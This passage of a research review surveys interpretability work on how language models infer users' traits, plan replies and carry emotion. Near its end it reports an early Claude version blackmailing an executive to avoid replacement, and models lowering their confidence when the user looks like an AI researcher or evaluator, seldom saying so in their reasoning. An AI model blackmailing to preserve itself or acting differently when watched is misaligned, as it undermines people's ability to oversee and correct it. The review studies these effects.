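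The models' replies showed much less of this. After stereotyped conversations in which the user had not stated their identity, Neplenbroek and colleagues asked direct questions such as "What is my race?" No model named the stereotyped group more than 2% of the time, for any group. Indirect questions sometimes revealed the assumption. After stereotypically Asian topics, for example, Llama answered a request for a story about a festival "from my culture" with one featuring Korean street food and K-pop.

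Steering worked when the user had stated an identity. Adding the probe's weights for that identity made it the most likely group in more than 77% of conversations, despite the stereotypes, and the models mentioned it more often in their answers. Steering towards "no information" worked less well for users who had stated nothing, and answers to indirect questions generally named the stereotyped group more often than before. The probe's "no information" class may therefore correspond to an introduction without personal details, and adding its direction doesn't necessarily remove an assumption the model has already made.

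### Beliefs revealed by later answers

The festival story reveals an assumption that Llama would almost never state outright. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a paper from Transluce, a research organisation that develops tools for understanding AI systems. The paper uses this idea to define a model's *revealed belief* about a user as the assumption that shows in its answers to follow-up questions. If a model answers "Where can I renew my driver's licence?" with the address of an office in Tokyo, the revealed belief is that the user lives in Japan.

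To measure a revealed belief, Choi and colleagues append a follow-up question to the conversation and have the model answer it several times. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, reads each answer and assigns a probability to every possible value of the attribute, including "none of the above". The revealed belief is the average of these probabilities across the answers. Unlike a survey answer, it measures what the model assumes, whether or not the assumption is right.

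The researchers then trained a *decoder* to predict revealed beliefs from activations. The decoder starts as a copy of the model under study. Its input is a row of placeholder tokens followed by a question in ordinary language, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" They replace the activations at the placeholders with activations recorded from the user's message, and train the decoder to answer correctly. The training examples cover 74 attributes. In each example, a system prompt reveals a fact about the user, who then asks a question to which that fact is relevant. For example, the system prompt might say that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user then asks how many calories to eat. The decoder receives activations only from the user's question, so it can't read the system prompt directly.

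Choi and colleagues judge a decoder by two criteria:

- *Consistency*: its answer should match the model's revealed belief.
- *Control*: if someone changes the activations so that the decoder's answer switches from "female" to "male", the model's later answers should change accordingly.

They tested consistency on PRISM, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots in which the participants also filled in a demographic survey. For Llama-3.1-8B, the decoder matched the participant's reported gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on the survey answers did. This is what one would expect if the decoder detects the model's assumptions, including the wrong ones. For the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the decoder matched the reported gender 47%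 of the time, compared with 26% when the researchers asked the model directly with an open question and 6% with a multiple-choice question.

The comparison with linear probes isn't entirely even. The decoder read activations from a whole user message, but the probes read only the last five template tokens before the reply. The probes therefore had less information, and it came from positions where a planned reply is more likely to be present. A wording-only baseline like Garg's would also help, since a classifier trained on the text of the conversations might predict the model's revealed beliefs too.

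### Why control was harder than reading

To test whether a decoder could be used to control the model, Choi and colleagues adjusted the model's activations in 20 small steps, each chosen to make the decoder more likely to give a target answer, and put the result back into the model. They compared a decoder that reads one middle layer with one that reads every layer. The two were about equally good at reading the activations, but only adjustments made with the all-layer decoder reliably changed the model's behaviour. That decoder's answers followed the model's behaviour more closely for gender than for country.

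Part of the reason may be that, before layer 15, attention has already copied some information about the user from their message to later tokens, so a change at layer 15 does not affect those copies. Alternatively, because the procedure searches for any change that makes the decoder output "male", it may have found one that has no effect on the model itself. This should be less likely with a decoder that reads every layer.

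Results from a third decoder favour the second explanation. It read the keys and values, the vectors that attention uses to pass information between tokens, at every layer. Changing them should affect everything that later tokens receive from the user's message. Yet this decoder read about as well as the others and controlled the model no better than the single-layer version.

The training data also affected reading and control differently. A decoder trained on an older, more general dataset was almost perfect at reading people's descriptions of themselves but worse at controlling the model. Training on examples that Choi and colleagues had not filtered made the decoder worse at reading but barely changed its control. A good score on either reading or control is weak evidence about the other.

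In a further experiment, Choi and colleagues changed the model without using the decoder. They looked for individual neurons that influenced which country the model assigned to a user, using the kind of circuit tracing set out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), and picked 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. One user mentioned starting every day with a bowl of kimchi jjigae, a Korean stew, and asked for a Wikipedia-style biography box. When the researchers pushed the France neurons towards extreme values during the user's message, the model became more likely to complete "country =" with France. The decoder's answers changed at about the same rate, although it had not been trained on such edits.

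This time the single-layer decoder tracked the change as well as the all-layer one. That fits the suspicion that the earlier edits fooled the decoder, because these edits weren't chosen for their effect on it. But the neurons might represent France in general rather than the user's nationality. Asking the model to write a biography box for the user's neighbour as well would help distinguish the two, since editing neurons that represent the user's nationality should change only the user's country.

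Circuit tracing can distinguish an inferred fact from the type of answer that the model is about to give. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* examines how Llama 3.1 8B names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Suppressing a group of "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Steering a single "say a capital" neuron made it name the state instead for a majority of 50 such questions. Nationality could work similarly, with some neurons representing the country and others preparing the model to name a country.

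### The cost of defining a belief by its effects

Consistency and control make the decoder's claims testable. However, a representation of the user that meets both criteria also carries information about the model's later answers and helps cause them, so it nearly fits the definition of a response plan.

Recording the activations before anyone asks the follow-up question helps separate a model's representation of the user from its planned response, because the activations can't contain a plan for answering that particular question. The PRISM test has this advantage, since the decoder read a message from the original conversation and the request for a biography came afterwards. In the synthetic tests, the decoder read the message whose reply supplied the revealed belief, so a decoder that detected the planned reply would have scored just as well. The 73% on PRISM is therefore better evidence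 of a user model than higher scores on the synthetic data would be, though it covers only gender in one model.

The beliefs a model reveals also depend on the request. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama to write a story about the user in the third person, the main character was almost always female. This looks more like a tendency in its storytelling than a belief about all users. They found two requests that seemed less biased, one for a biography box and one for an obituary, and kept only the conversations in which both requests revealed the same gender. For the other attributes, and for the 70B model, they found only heavily biased requests.

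A larger problem is that the method leaves out inferences that don't affect the reply. For the 8B model, Choi and colleagues began with 399,232 synthetic examples and kept the 78,964 (about one in five) in which the reply showed the trait given in the system prompt. Many of the others were probably poor examples, such as questions for which the trait made no difference. But some may be cases in which the model represented the trait and didn't act on it, which are the cases needed to separate its representation of the user from its planned response.

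Choi and colleagues accept this limitation. They doubt that a model's "true" representation of a user is well defined, and they consider it enough to predict the model's behaviour across many situations. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, training interpretability assistants to predict what a model will do. Predicting behaviour is enough for some purposes, but it is less suitable for detecting a distressed user who is about to get a dry reply, because the reply may show no sign of the distress.

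### Inferences that go unused

The forum post *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* may describe an inference of this kind. Its author trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B to sort users into children, adolescents, adults and older adults, and some of the probes reached 95% accuracy. When the author asked the model for the user's age group, it overwhelmingly answered "child", whoever the user was. It did no better when the author gave each age group a random six-character code and asked for the right code.

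Adding the probe direction for the correct age group improved both results, and steering away from it made the codes less accurate. The author concludes that steering can "unlock" knowledge the model already has. But steering towards the correct group supplies the answer, so the model would improve even if it had never worked out the user's age. The improvement in the codes does suggest that the direction influences a representation the model can use in more than one way, because a direction that only promoted the word "adult" wouldn't help the model produce a random code.

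The probes were trained on 600 of Chen and colleagues' conversations, so Garg's caution applies here too. They could be detecting words associated with an age group. A message about dinosaurs and candy activated the "child" direction, and the post's author found that age-related nouns were responsible. Sensitivity to childish or adult vocabulary would also explain why the probe usually switched to the new age group within one or two turns when a different person took over partway through a conversation without saying so.

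An informal experiment on wealth used much stronger models and no probes. One simulated user mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and another mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both then asked the same question about salary. Gemini 3.1 Pro suggested about $147,500 to the first and $145,000 to the second. When asked afterwards to guess their current incomes, it estimated $800,000 to $1 million for the first and around $85,000 for the second. Its salary suggestions differed by only about 2%, even though its income estimates differed roughly tenfold.

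Gemini might have estimated the incomes only when the experimenter asked about them, after it had written the advice. In that case, it had no estimate to ignore while writing. Probing an open model just before it gives the salary advice would help settle this. The effect of apparent traits also varied with the topic. In the same series of experiments, a chatty book request with an emoji was more likely to get romance recommendations, while a blunt request was more likely to get science fiction and thrillers.

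### Influences that go unmentioned

Conversely, an inference can affect the reply without appearing in the model's explanation of it. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published a study of *user awareness*, their term for a model's ability to recognise who it is talking to and use that information. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can include the user's email address in the model's input. The researchers gave Claude 280 different user identities this way, along with a short note giving the user's name and job. The tasks were unrelated to the user. In one, Claude chose an action in an ethical dilemma and then estimated how likely it was to follow through. In others, it estimated its chance of solving a hard problem, graded a response or handled a borderline request.

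Claude was slightly less confident when the user appeared to be a well-known person in AI. Compared with ordinary users, its confidence that it would follow through fell by 1.4 percentage points on average, and its estimated chance of solving hard problems fell by 1.5 points. It also gave slightly lower grades. The effects were much larger for a few people. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, its confidence in following through fell by 5 points, nearly eight standard deviations outside the range for ordinary users.

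The design pairs each well-known person in AI with an invented name at the same affiliation, to separate the effect of a famous name from that of a famous employer. The invented names shifted Claude's answers in the same direction as the real ones but by less, so recognising the person seems to add to the effect of the employer.

Claude hardly ever mentioned the user's identity in its reasoning. Across the main experiments, a judge model found an explicit mention of a recognisable user in 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%), though the researchers could see only summaries of these models' reasoning. With reasoning switched off, the identities of well-known people in AI still lowered Claude's confidence in its own actions by 1.1 to 1.3 points.

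When the note stated the user's expertise, describing an unknown Anthropic employee who tested Claude for misaligned behaviour, Claude's confidence also fell, but it often reasoned openly about the situation. For some of these identities, it mentioned a possible evaluation in 48% of responses. Switching reasoning off weakened these shifts much more than the shifts caused by famous names. Information about the user can apparently affect a reply either through written reasoning or through internal activity that does not appear in the text.

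Zhong and colleagues repeated two of the tasks on 24 models from six families, comparing Askell's identity with ordinary ones. Confidence was lower with Askell's identity in 22 of the models, significantly in 16. Older models mentioned the user's identity more often in their reasoning traces. GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of traces and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, compared with less than 3% for the latest GPT and Claude models. Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 63%, was an exception among recent models.

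The study measured only behaviour, so it can't show how the name affects the answer. Claude may represent the user as an expert who will notice overconfidence, and adjust its reply accordingly. Or Claude may simply associate the name with cautious writing about AI, which could change the tone of the reply without any estimate of what the user knows or wants.

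## Evidence that a reply is planned before it is written

Suppose a probe at the colon can predict that the reply to the dismissed employee will mention severance pay. The model may already have planned to mention it, or the probe may have detected only the fifteen years of service stated in the message. A reply to someone who has worked that long is likely to mention severance pay eventually, so the probe could make the same prediction in either case.

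Each part of the definition of a response plan therefore needs its own test. Recording activations no later than the handoff token ensures that they precede the reply. To show that the activations carry information about the reply, researchers need a probe that predicts it from them better than a predictor given only the conversation text. Showing that the activations help cause the reply requires an intervention, such as steering or patching.

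The model's estimate of the user's distress would also pass these tests if they were taken literally, because it is present early, predicts a sympathetic reply and helps cause it. A researcher should therefore be able to change the planned outcome without changing the model's information about the message, and the reply should then move toward the new outcome. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a further requirement from Hanna and Ameisen (2026), that the intervention should also affect the words that prepare for the outcome.

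A model can plan as little as one word ahead. One of the researchers gives an example in a comment on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a forum post about Anthropic's interpretability work: Claude answers "What do you call someone who studies the stars?" with "An astronomer". The model can't reliably choose "An" over "A" unless it already has some information about the next word.

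### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu et al., 2024) distinguishes two reasons why an activation might predict words several tokens away. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something because a later token will need it, even though it doesn't help with the next token. With *breadcrumbs*, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and the same information turns out to be useful later. For example, information about job loss at the colon helps the model choose an opening such as "I'm sorry", and it also makes the word "severance" more likely fifty words later, even if the model hasn't prepared anything for that word.

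Wu and colleagues measured pre-caching, in which a model computes something at one position that improves its predictions at later ones. They used *myopic training*, which doesn't reward a model for doing this. If a model trained this way predicts text almost as well as an ordinary model, the ordinary model can't be gaining much from pre-caching. That was roughly the result for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models.

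*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) describes a follow-up test on Gemma 2. The researchers trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from a single activation. At every distance, how much the map relied on a feature correlated negatively with how much pre-caching had contributed to that feature. Over this short range, then, most of the information about upcoming text that can be read from Gemma 2's activations seems to be breadcrumbs.

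How far ahead the information reaches also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) compressed the activations from before a model's first output into a short code and measured how much information the code contained about each later token. When the text followed an artificial grammar, in which nearby symbols constrain one another, the code contained information mainly about the next few tokens. When the model wrote out a path through a graph, the code also contained a good deal of information about tokens further along. Looking ahead is more useful in the path task because one wrong turn can put the goal out of reach.

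### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known evidence of planning in a commercial model comes from a rhyming couplet. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that the model improvised, writing most of the line with no ending in mind and then picking a last word that both rhymed and made sense.

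They built an attribution graph backwards from the word "rabbit". It led to the line break after "grab it", a token that the model processes before it writes any of the second line. The graph has three main steps:

1. Features at "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for words with a similar ending.
2. At the line break, these rhyme features activate features for particular candidates, including "rabbit" and "habit".
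3. The candidate features activate others, at the end of the second line, that promote "rabbit" as the next token.

The same "rabbit" features appeared in the graph for "like", an earlier word in the line. They promoted features for comparisons, which tend to be active just before phrases such as "like a". The planned ending therefore seems to have influenced the words leading up to it as well as the last word.

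Lindsey and colleagues tested this by intervening on Claude. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model changed the middle of the line to suit "habit". They also suppressed both candidates and injected a "green" feature, taken from another poem, at one token position at a time. The probability of the last word changed only when they intervened at the line break. They then injected either "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time.

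The "green" injections are the most convincing part of the evidence. One poem opened with "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and after the injection Claude continued "Upon the meadow's verdant green." Nothing in the opening line suggested "green", and the word doesn't rhyme with "light". Yet the model wrote a sensible line ending in "green", and mentioned a meadow first so that the colour fit. This is what we would expect if the feature represents how the line will end, and it is hard to explain if the feature only represents something about the previous line.

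Still, this is a plan for one word, seven or eight words ahead. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either their dictionary of features lacks many of the words, or Claude sometimes improvises.

Attribution graphs also leave out a lot. Each one includes *error nodes*, which represent the difference between the original model and its readable substitute, and nobody can interpret them. Researchers then prune the graph to its most influential parts. Holding the attention patterns fixed can also hide a whole step. In another example from the same paper, Claude has to name the opposite of "small", and the graph misses a crucial step that seems to work by changing the attention patterns.

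Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. So failing to find a plan in a graph is weak evidence that the model has no plan.

### Readable in many models, used in few

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for rhyme planning in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They used both probing and patching, which gave very different impressions.

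The models completed rhyming couplets, and probes were used to predict the rhyming word from the activation at the line break, on average eight tokens before the model wrote it. When predicting eight tokens ahead, probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies in ordinary text, but far better in couplets. In the largest model of each family, they also predicted the rhyme more accurately from the line break than from the first word of the new line. The difference in accuracy rose from 0.11 in the smallest Gemma-3 model to 0.38 in the largest.

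Ma and Rui raise an objection to their own result. If the model attends from the line break to the last word of the first line, the activation at the line break will contain information about the rhyme, whether or not any later step uses it. Probing alone therefore can't distinguish a plan from this passive accumulation.

Ma and Rui used patching on pairs of opening lines that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and checked whether the model's next line now rhymed with "fear". Patching the last word, for example, led one model to write "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they patched every layer at a single position.

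| Model | Patching the last word | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only one of the 14 models in which the line break clearly mattered. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, influence over the rhyme shifted from the last word to the line break around layer 30. At layer 33, patching the line break switched the rhyme 63% of the time. They traced this shift to five attention heads, units within an attention layer that each move information in their own way. Patching only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break still switched the rhyme 57% of the time, while patching random sets of heads had no effect. The figures come from only five pairs of lines, and the rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs, but the contrast with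 the other models is too large to be due to chance in sampling.

The other 13 models apparently go back to the last word of the first line to produce the rhyme. The copy at the line break makes little difference to what they write. The same could easily happen at the handoff token. A probe at the colon might predict a sympathetic reply very well, even if the model writes that reply by drawing on the earlier words "fired" and "fifteen years".

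Even in Gemma-3-27B, the evidence for a plan is weaker than in Claude. The patch changes the sound that the second line has to match. That sound is a property of the first line, so the model could carry it over to the line break without having chosen a word. An experiment like the "green" injection would help settle whether the model has chosen one, because "green" didn't match anything in the poem.

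In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) repeated the injection experiment on two much smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one poem, injecting a feature for "around" into Gemma raised the probability of that word from about one in twenty million to 46%, but only at the last token of the prompt. This result shows little about planning, because the prompt stopped just before the rhyming word and the model predicts that word from the last token. In further experiments, the same intervention at the line break had no effect in either model.

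Other studies found more planning in open models. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) applied simple steering, instead of feature dictionaries, to many models. They report that steering could change the rhyme a model produced or its answer to a question. Jacopin reports that Hanna and Ameisen reproduced rhyme planning in Qwen3, the family in which Ma and Rui found no effect at the line break at any size.

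Part of the disagreement is probably about location. Ma and Rui note that in most of the models Maar and colleagues steered, the effective position was the last word of the line. A model could prepare its ending from there without moving the information to the line break. Location matters for reading plans from activations, because a probe in the wrong place may read a copy of the information that the model does not use.

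### The chosen answer and the rejected one

Claude had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active before it wrote the line. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tested whether a model represents an option that it is about to reject, and set a demanding standard for such claims. The researcher has to define the future content in advance and measure it at a stated point before the output. The signal should change when the alternative changes. Controls should rule out the possibility that the probe reconstructs its answer from the prompt, the model's choice or the list of candidates. The researcher must also show that the probe can detect content known to be present. Meeting this standard would show that the model represents the content, but showing that the model uses it would still require an intervention.

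In Sion's experiments, Gemma-4-31B read the rules of a small maze with two opening moves, A and B, and answered with one letter. Sion recorded the activations at the last template token before the answer and trained a probe to identify a particular state on the path that the model didn't take. The mazes came in pairs that differed along the rejected path, and the probe had to be right about both mazes in a pair. Sion fixed the probe and the success criteria before running the final test once, on 293 pairs.

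The probe succeeded on 2.0% of the pairs, about what guessing would give. A simple predictor that used seven features of the text and the model's answer, but not the activations, succeeded on 19.5%.

This result doesn't show that the rejected path is unrepresented, because the probe was faulty and couldn't reliably identify even states that the prompt named. An improved probe did much better, but there were only two states at the depth in question, one on each path, so a probe that identified the state on the chosen path could infer the other by elimination. A predictor that worked by elimination was right on 82% of pairs, compared with 69% for the improved probe. Similarly, if every test conversation gets either a comforting or a practical reply, a probe that seems to detect the rejected reply may only be detecting the planned one.

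Sion then designed new pairs of mazes in which the chosen path stayed the same and the rejected path continued through a different state. The probe passed its checks this time. It identified a labelled state on the chosen path from twelve candidates 89% of the time, and the continuation of that path 76% of the time. For the rejected path, it was right in 52.1% of mazes, where guessing would give 50%.

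The model's choice of A or B, however, was readable with 97% to 100% accuracy, depending on the layer. Such high accuracy is partly to be expected, because the letter was the next token and the architecture requires the last layer to contain it. The result for the rejected path is more interesting, but it covers only one model, one task and one type of probe. Sion also measured at the last moment before the answer, when the model may already have discarded the alternative.

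### Properties of the whole reply

A plan for a reply to a distressed user would cover broader features than a letter or a rhyme, such as the reply's length, its tone or whether it gives advice. Dong and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Jung and colleagues, used activations from the prompt to predict a response's length, its number of reasoning steps and the choice of characters in a story.

Like predictions of a user's traits, these predictions need to be compared with predictions made from the text alone, since anyone who reads "Explain this in one sentence" can predict a short reply. The same applies to probes for a reply's emotion or for refusal, and to persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits.

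Jung and colleagues made this comparison for stories. They gave four models the same instruction, "Write a long story", so that the prompts would not differ, and collected 500 stories from each. Another language model marked the main events and labelled each one by whether it changed a character's mind or feelings, a relationship, or the world of the story. At the end of each event, linear probes predicted the labels of the events still to come.

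In all four models, the probes beat a constant guess for at least the next four events. Jung and colleagues also trained predictors on text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the story so far. The probes clearly outperformed these predictors only for the next event, where their average precision was 0.04 to 0.09 higher. For later events, the activations offered no clear advantage over the text, so the probes may have been detecting the direction in which the story was already moving.

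When Jung and colleagues steered OLMo-3.1-32B along the direction for upcoming social events, the share of such events rose or fell as intended, but only at high steering strengths, which also made the stories somewhat worse. In a smaller trial, the same method did not give comparable control over Gemma-4-31B, although Gemma's activations had been the easiest of all to read. Because the steering continued at every token while the model wrote, the OLMo result shows that the direction can influence a story in progress, but not that the model had a plan for the story at the handoff token.

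### When the model reasons first

Many current models write out long reasoning before they reply, so their conversations have two handoffs, one before the reasoning and one before the final answer. A model that has planned little of its reply at the first handoff may have planned nearly all of it by the second.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model received a grid with walls and a goal, reasoned, and then moved one step up, down, left or right. The researchers trained a small decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from three tokens, taken either just before the reasoning began or just after it ended.

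The decoder predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time from activations before reasoning and 66.5% from those after it, compared with 25% for guessing. For sequences of five or more moves, the activations from before reasoning were the better source, although accuracy was low. The decoder got the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The activations revealed less about the situation after reasoning, as the accuracy of a separate probe that reconstructed the grid's layout fell from about 75% to 60%.

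Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model from a broad plan towards the next action. However, the evidence for longer plans may be weaker than it seems. The model chose its moves one at a time, so most of the ten moves belonged to later replies. A decoder with access to a rough map of the grid could predict some of them even if the model had not yet planned a route. If the decoders were solving the maze themselves, larger ones should do better. The researchers found that they did not consistently do so, which partly addresses this concern.

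The causal test also failed at the handoff, where patching a single layer at the template tokens did not change the model's moves. Patching changed the moves only when applied to all layers at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or the token just before the move. By the strict definition, Arghal and colleagues found information about future moves at the handoff but did not establish a plan there.

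In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) interrupted the same model at many points in its reasoning, forced it to choose a move and recorded the probability of each option. The move that the model eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 over the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 over the last quarter. The model's preferred move changed six times on average before settling, which in the median case happened about halfway through the reasoning.

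In 753 decisions, Okcu and colleagues could identify the point at which the model committed to a move in writing. Its forced choice had almost always settled before that, by a median of 523 tokens. The forced choices must have picked up something that was already developing, because they agreed with the final move long before the reasoning named it. This early agreement is evidence against the concern that forcing a choice creates the preference, much as asking a model about its state can change that state.

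The model's choice of move was easier to change through the text than through the activations. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the reasoning saying that the second-favourite move was correct, the model switched to it every time if the move it would otherwise have made had a probability below 0.7. Even when that probability was 0.95 or higher, the model switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases. Adding a direction for a particular move to the activations of the last few reasoning tokens produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random direction did. Replacing those activations with ones from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

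These failures suggest that once a model has reasoned at length, much of what determines its answer is in the written reasoning, and that the model keeps using that reasoning as it generates later tokens. A probe at the first handoff, before the reasoning is written, would miss it. The plan may still be present in the activations, since the researchers tried only certain layers and certain kinds of edit.

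The same experiments also provide evidence on whether a model's planned action can change while its representation of the situation stays the same. Okcu and colleagues asked the model, in separate runs, six questions about the current state of the grid, such as whether the door was open. Of the 682 changes in the preferred move, only 14 came with a change in whether any of those answers was correct, so the model had usually not corrected a mistake about the grid when its preferred move changed. If the same holds in conversation, a model could move from comforting the dismissed employee to explaining notice periods while its estimate of the employee's distress stayed the same. Testing this requires messages from people, because the grid task involves no feelings for the model to estimate.

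## The user's emotion and the emotion of the reply

Sofroniew and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with messages of this kind. They measured emotion in the model's activations near the end of the user's message and again at the handoff token. The two measurements had little in common, and the one at the handoff token better predicted the emotion of the reply. This is the most direct evidence that a chat model separates its user's emotion from the emotion of its own reply. However, the test was very small, and the paper's other experiments suggest that the measured emotion doesn't strictly belong to either the user or the Assistant.

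### Building emotion vectors from stories

The researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and had Claude write short stories about characters who felt each one. Claude wrote 12 stories for each combination of emotion and topic, using 100 topics such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice, for 205,200 stories in total. They told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so a story about an angry character had to show the anger through actions, dialogue and physical sensations. This makes it less likely that a vector merely detects the name of the emotion.

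To build the vector for an emotion e, the researchers recorded Claude's activations on the stories about e and averaged them over all tokens from the 50th on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then subtracted the average across all the emotions. Some of what remained had nothing to do with emotion, so they also recorded activations on deliberately unemotional dialogues, found the directions that accounted for half of the variation in them, and removed those directions from every vector. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

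The "sad" vector promotes words such as "grief" and "tears", and vectors for similar emotions point in similar directions. The vectors vary most along an axis from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, and positions on this axis correlate at 0.81 with people's ratings of *valence*, or pleasantness. Positions on a second axis correlate at 0.66 with ratings of *arousal*, or intensity.

The vectors don't specify who has the emotion. In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude "How does he feel?", without saying who "he" was, and steered the answer with the "happy" vector. Claude described an elated man. When they asked "How do you feel?", the same vector made Claude describe itself as content and energized. A high reading for sadness therefore doesn't show whether the sad person is the user, the Assistant or a character in a story.

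### Eight messages

The researchers first measured the vectors at the handoff token for twelve messages about emotional events, such as a child's first steps or the death of a dog. The active vectors generally matched the event, but the tone of a fitting reply would match it too. The "loving" vector was active for all twelve messages, including the angry and frightened ones, which suggested that some of the activity reflected the planned reply.

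They then wrote eight messages for which they expected the reply's emotion to differ from the user's. Each message ends with "What do you think?"

| The user's message | Apparent mood | How Claude's reply begins |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems make the user nervous | nervous | calls this a reasonable reaction |
| The boss fired the user after fifteen years | upset | calls it a rough situation |
| Claude's last response was a waste of time | annoyed | thanks the user for being direct |
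| The user has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency | unworried | expresses concern |
| The user has had chest pains for weeks and is sure they are nothing | unworried | begins to urge proper medical attention |
| The user will drive all night after 24 hours without sleep | unworried | calls the plan risky |
| The user has to write another boring report | bored | cheerfully defends boring reports |
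| The user has learned that honey never spoils | amazed | shares the amazement |

The researchers found a correlation of only 0.11 between readings at a period token near the end of each message and readings at the handoff token. The reading for the "loving" vector rose substantially between the two positions in every case. The user's excitement tended to carry over when it suited the reply, whereas fearful or critical messages were followed by calm.

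Next, Sofroniew and colleagues let Claude write the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the readings over those tokens. The readings at the handoff token correlated with this average at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the readings at the user's punctuation. Squaring these correlations shows that the handoff readings account for about 76% of the variation in the average, and the punctuation readings for about 35%. They conclude that the handoff token holds "prepared" emotional content that the model carries into its reply.

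Eight messages are a very small sample for this conclusion. If each message counts as one independent observation, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.2 to 0.9 for the user's punctuation and about 0.4 to nearly 1 for the handoff token. Measuring many emotions for each message adds data points, but they are far from independent, since a message that activates "sad" will usually activate "gloomy" too.

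The three correlations are also hard to reconcile. If two quantities correlate with a third at 0.59 and 0.87, their correlation with each other must be at least

0.59 × 0.87 − √((1 − 0.59²)(1 − 0.87²)) ≈ 0.115

The reported 0.11 is just below this limit. Rounding could explain the gap, but only if the emotion of the reply were almost exactly a weighted sum of the readings at the two earlier positions, which would be surprising in real data. More likely, the 0.11 comes from a different selection of emotions than the other two figures.

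The correlation could be high even if the model had planned nothing about the particular reply. For example, if "loving" is always high and "desperate" always low when the Assistant is speaking, the readings at the handoff token will resemble those in the reply, whatever the user wrote. Comparing each handoff token with the reply to a different message would show how much of the 0.87 correlation comes from this general tone.

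The choice of token in the user's message also matters. Every message ends with a question, so the period comes before "What do you think?", and at that point the model has not yet processed the whole message. Some of the change between the two positions may already have happened by the question mark, which is the last token of the user's message.

### The same message before and after training

In a crossed design, the same message would receive replies with different emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues came close to this by giving the same messages to the base model, which had only learned to predict text, and to the finished Claude Sonnet 4.5. When a user called the model wise and basically perfect, the base model replied that it was flattered, while the finished model wrote that such praise made it "a bit uncomfortable". At the handoff token, "happy", "excited" and "jubilant" were less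 active in the finished model than in the base model, and "uneasy" and "troubled" were more active.

The user is equally enthusiastic in both cases, so this change fits the reply's emotion better than the user's. Across the messages, the differences between the two models were also larger in later layers, which are closer to the output.

However, much of the change depended little on the particular message. The shifts on emotionally difficult messages correlated at 0.90 with the shifts on neutral questions. Training seems to have made the Assistant more subdued in general, which would alter the handoff token whether or not the model had planned a specific reply.

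Neither comparison shows that the activity at the handoff token causes the emotion of the reply. The vectors can influence behaviour. In one scenario, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so 22% of the time without steering, 72% of the time when the researchers added the "desperate" vector, and never when they added the "calm" vector. But they steered throughout the scenario, not only at the handoff token, so the result isn't evidence of a plan at that token.

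### The emotion that matters at each token

Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the vectors as tracking whichever emotion is most relevant at the current token for understanding the text and predicting what comes next. This is often the user's emotion on the user's tokens and usually the emotion of the reply on the Assistant's tokens. For example, in a conversation with an overexcited user, the "calm" vector was inactive on the user's exclamations and became active on Claude's measured answer, starting at the colon before it.

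The same pattern appears within a single speaker's text when it describes two people. The researchers wrote 16 passages in which two people feel different emotions, and a final sentence mentions both people again. When the text referred back to a calm friend with a word such as "her", the "calm" vector became active again in the later layers, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low.

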